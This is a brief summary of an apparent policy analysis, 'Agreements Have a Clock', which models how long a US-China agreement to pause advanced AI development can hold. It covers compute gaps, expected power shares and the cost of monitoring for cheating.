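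*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how a gap in computing power can both help and hurt an agreement between two countries to pause. Each country must be able to detect cheating in time to respond. In the main example, this becomes too expensive after 18.9 months because growing computing power makes cheating faster. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the agreement would fail from the start. Keeping China short of chips therefore gives the United States more time to respond. But the agreement also fixes each country's share of power over advanced AI. If China expected a 45 per cent share instead of half, it would have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last only 10.8 months.

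The cost of monitoring has an even larger effect. Halving it would keep the agreement workable for 31.8 months, while doubling it would make an agreement unworkable from the start. A second supply chain and a large stock of smuggled chips would both raise that cost.
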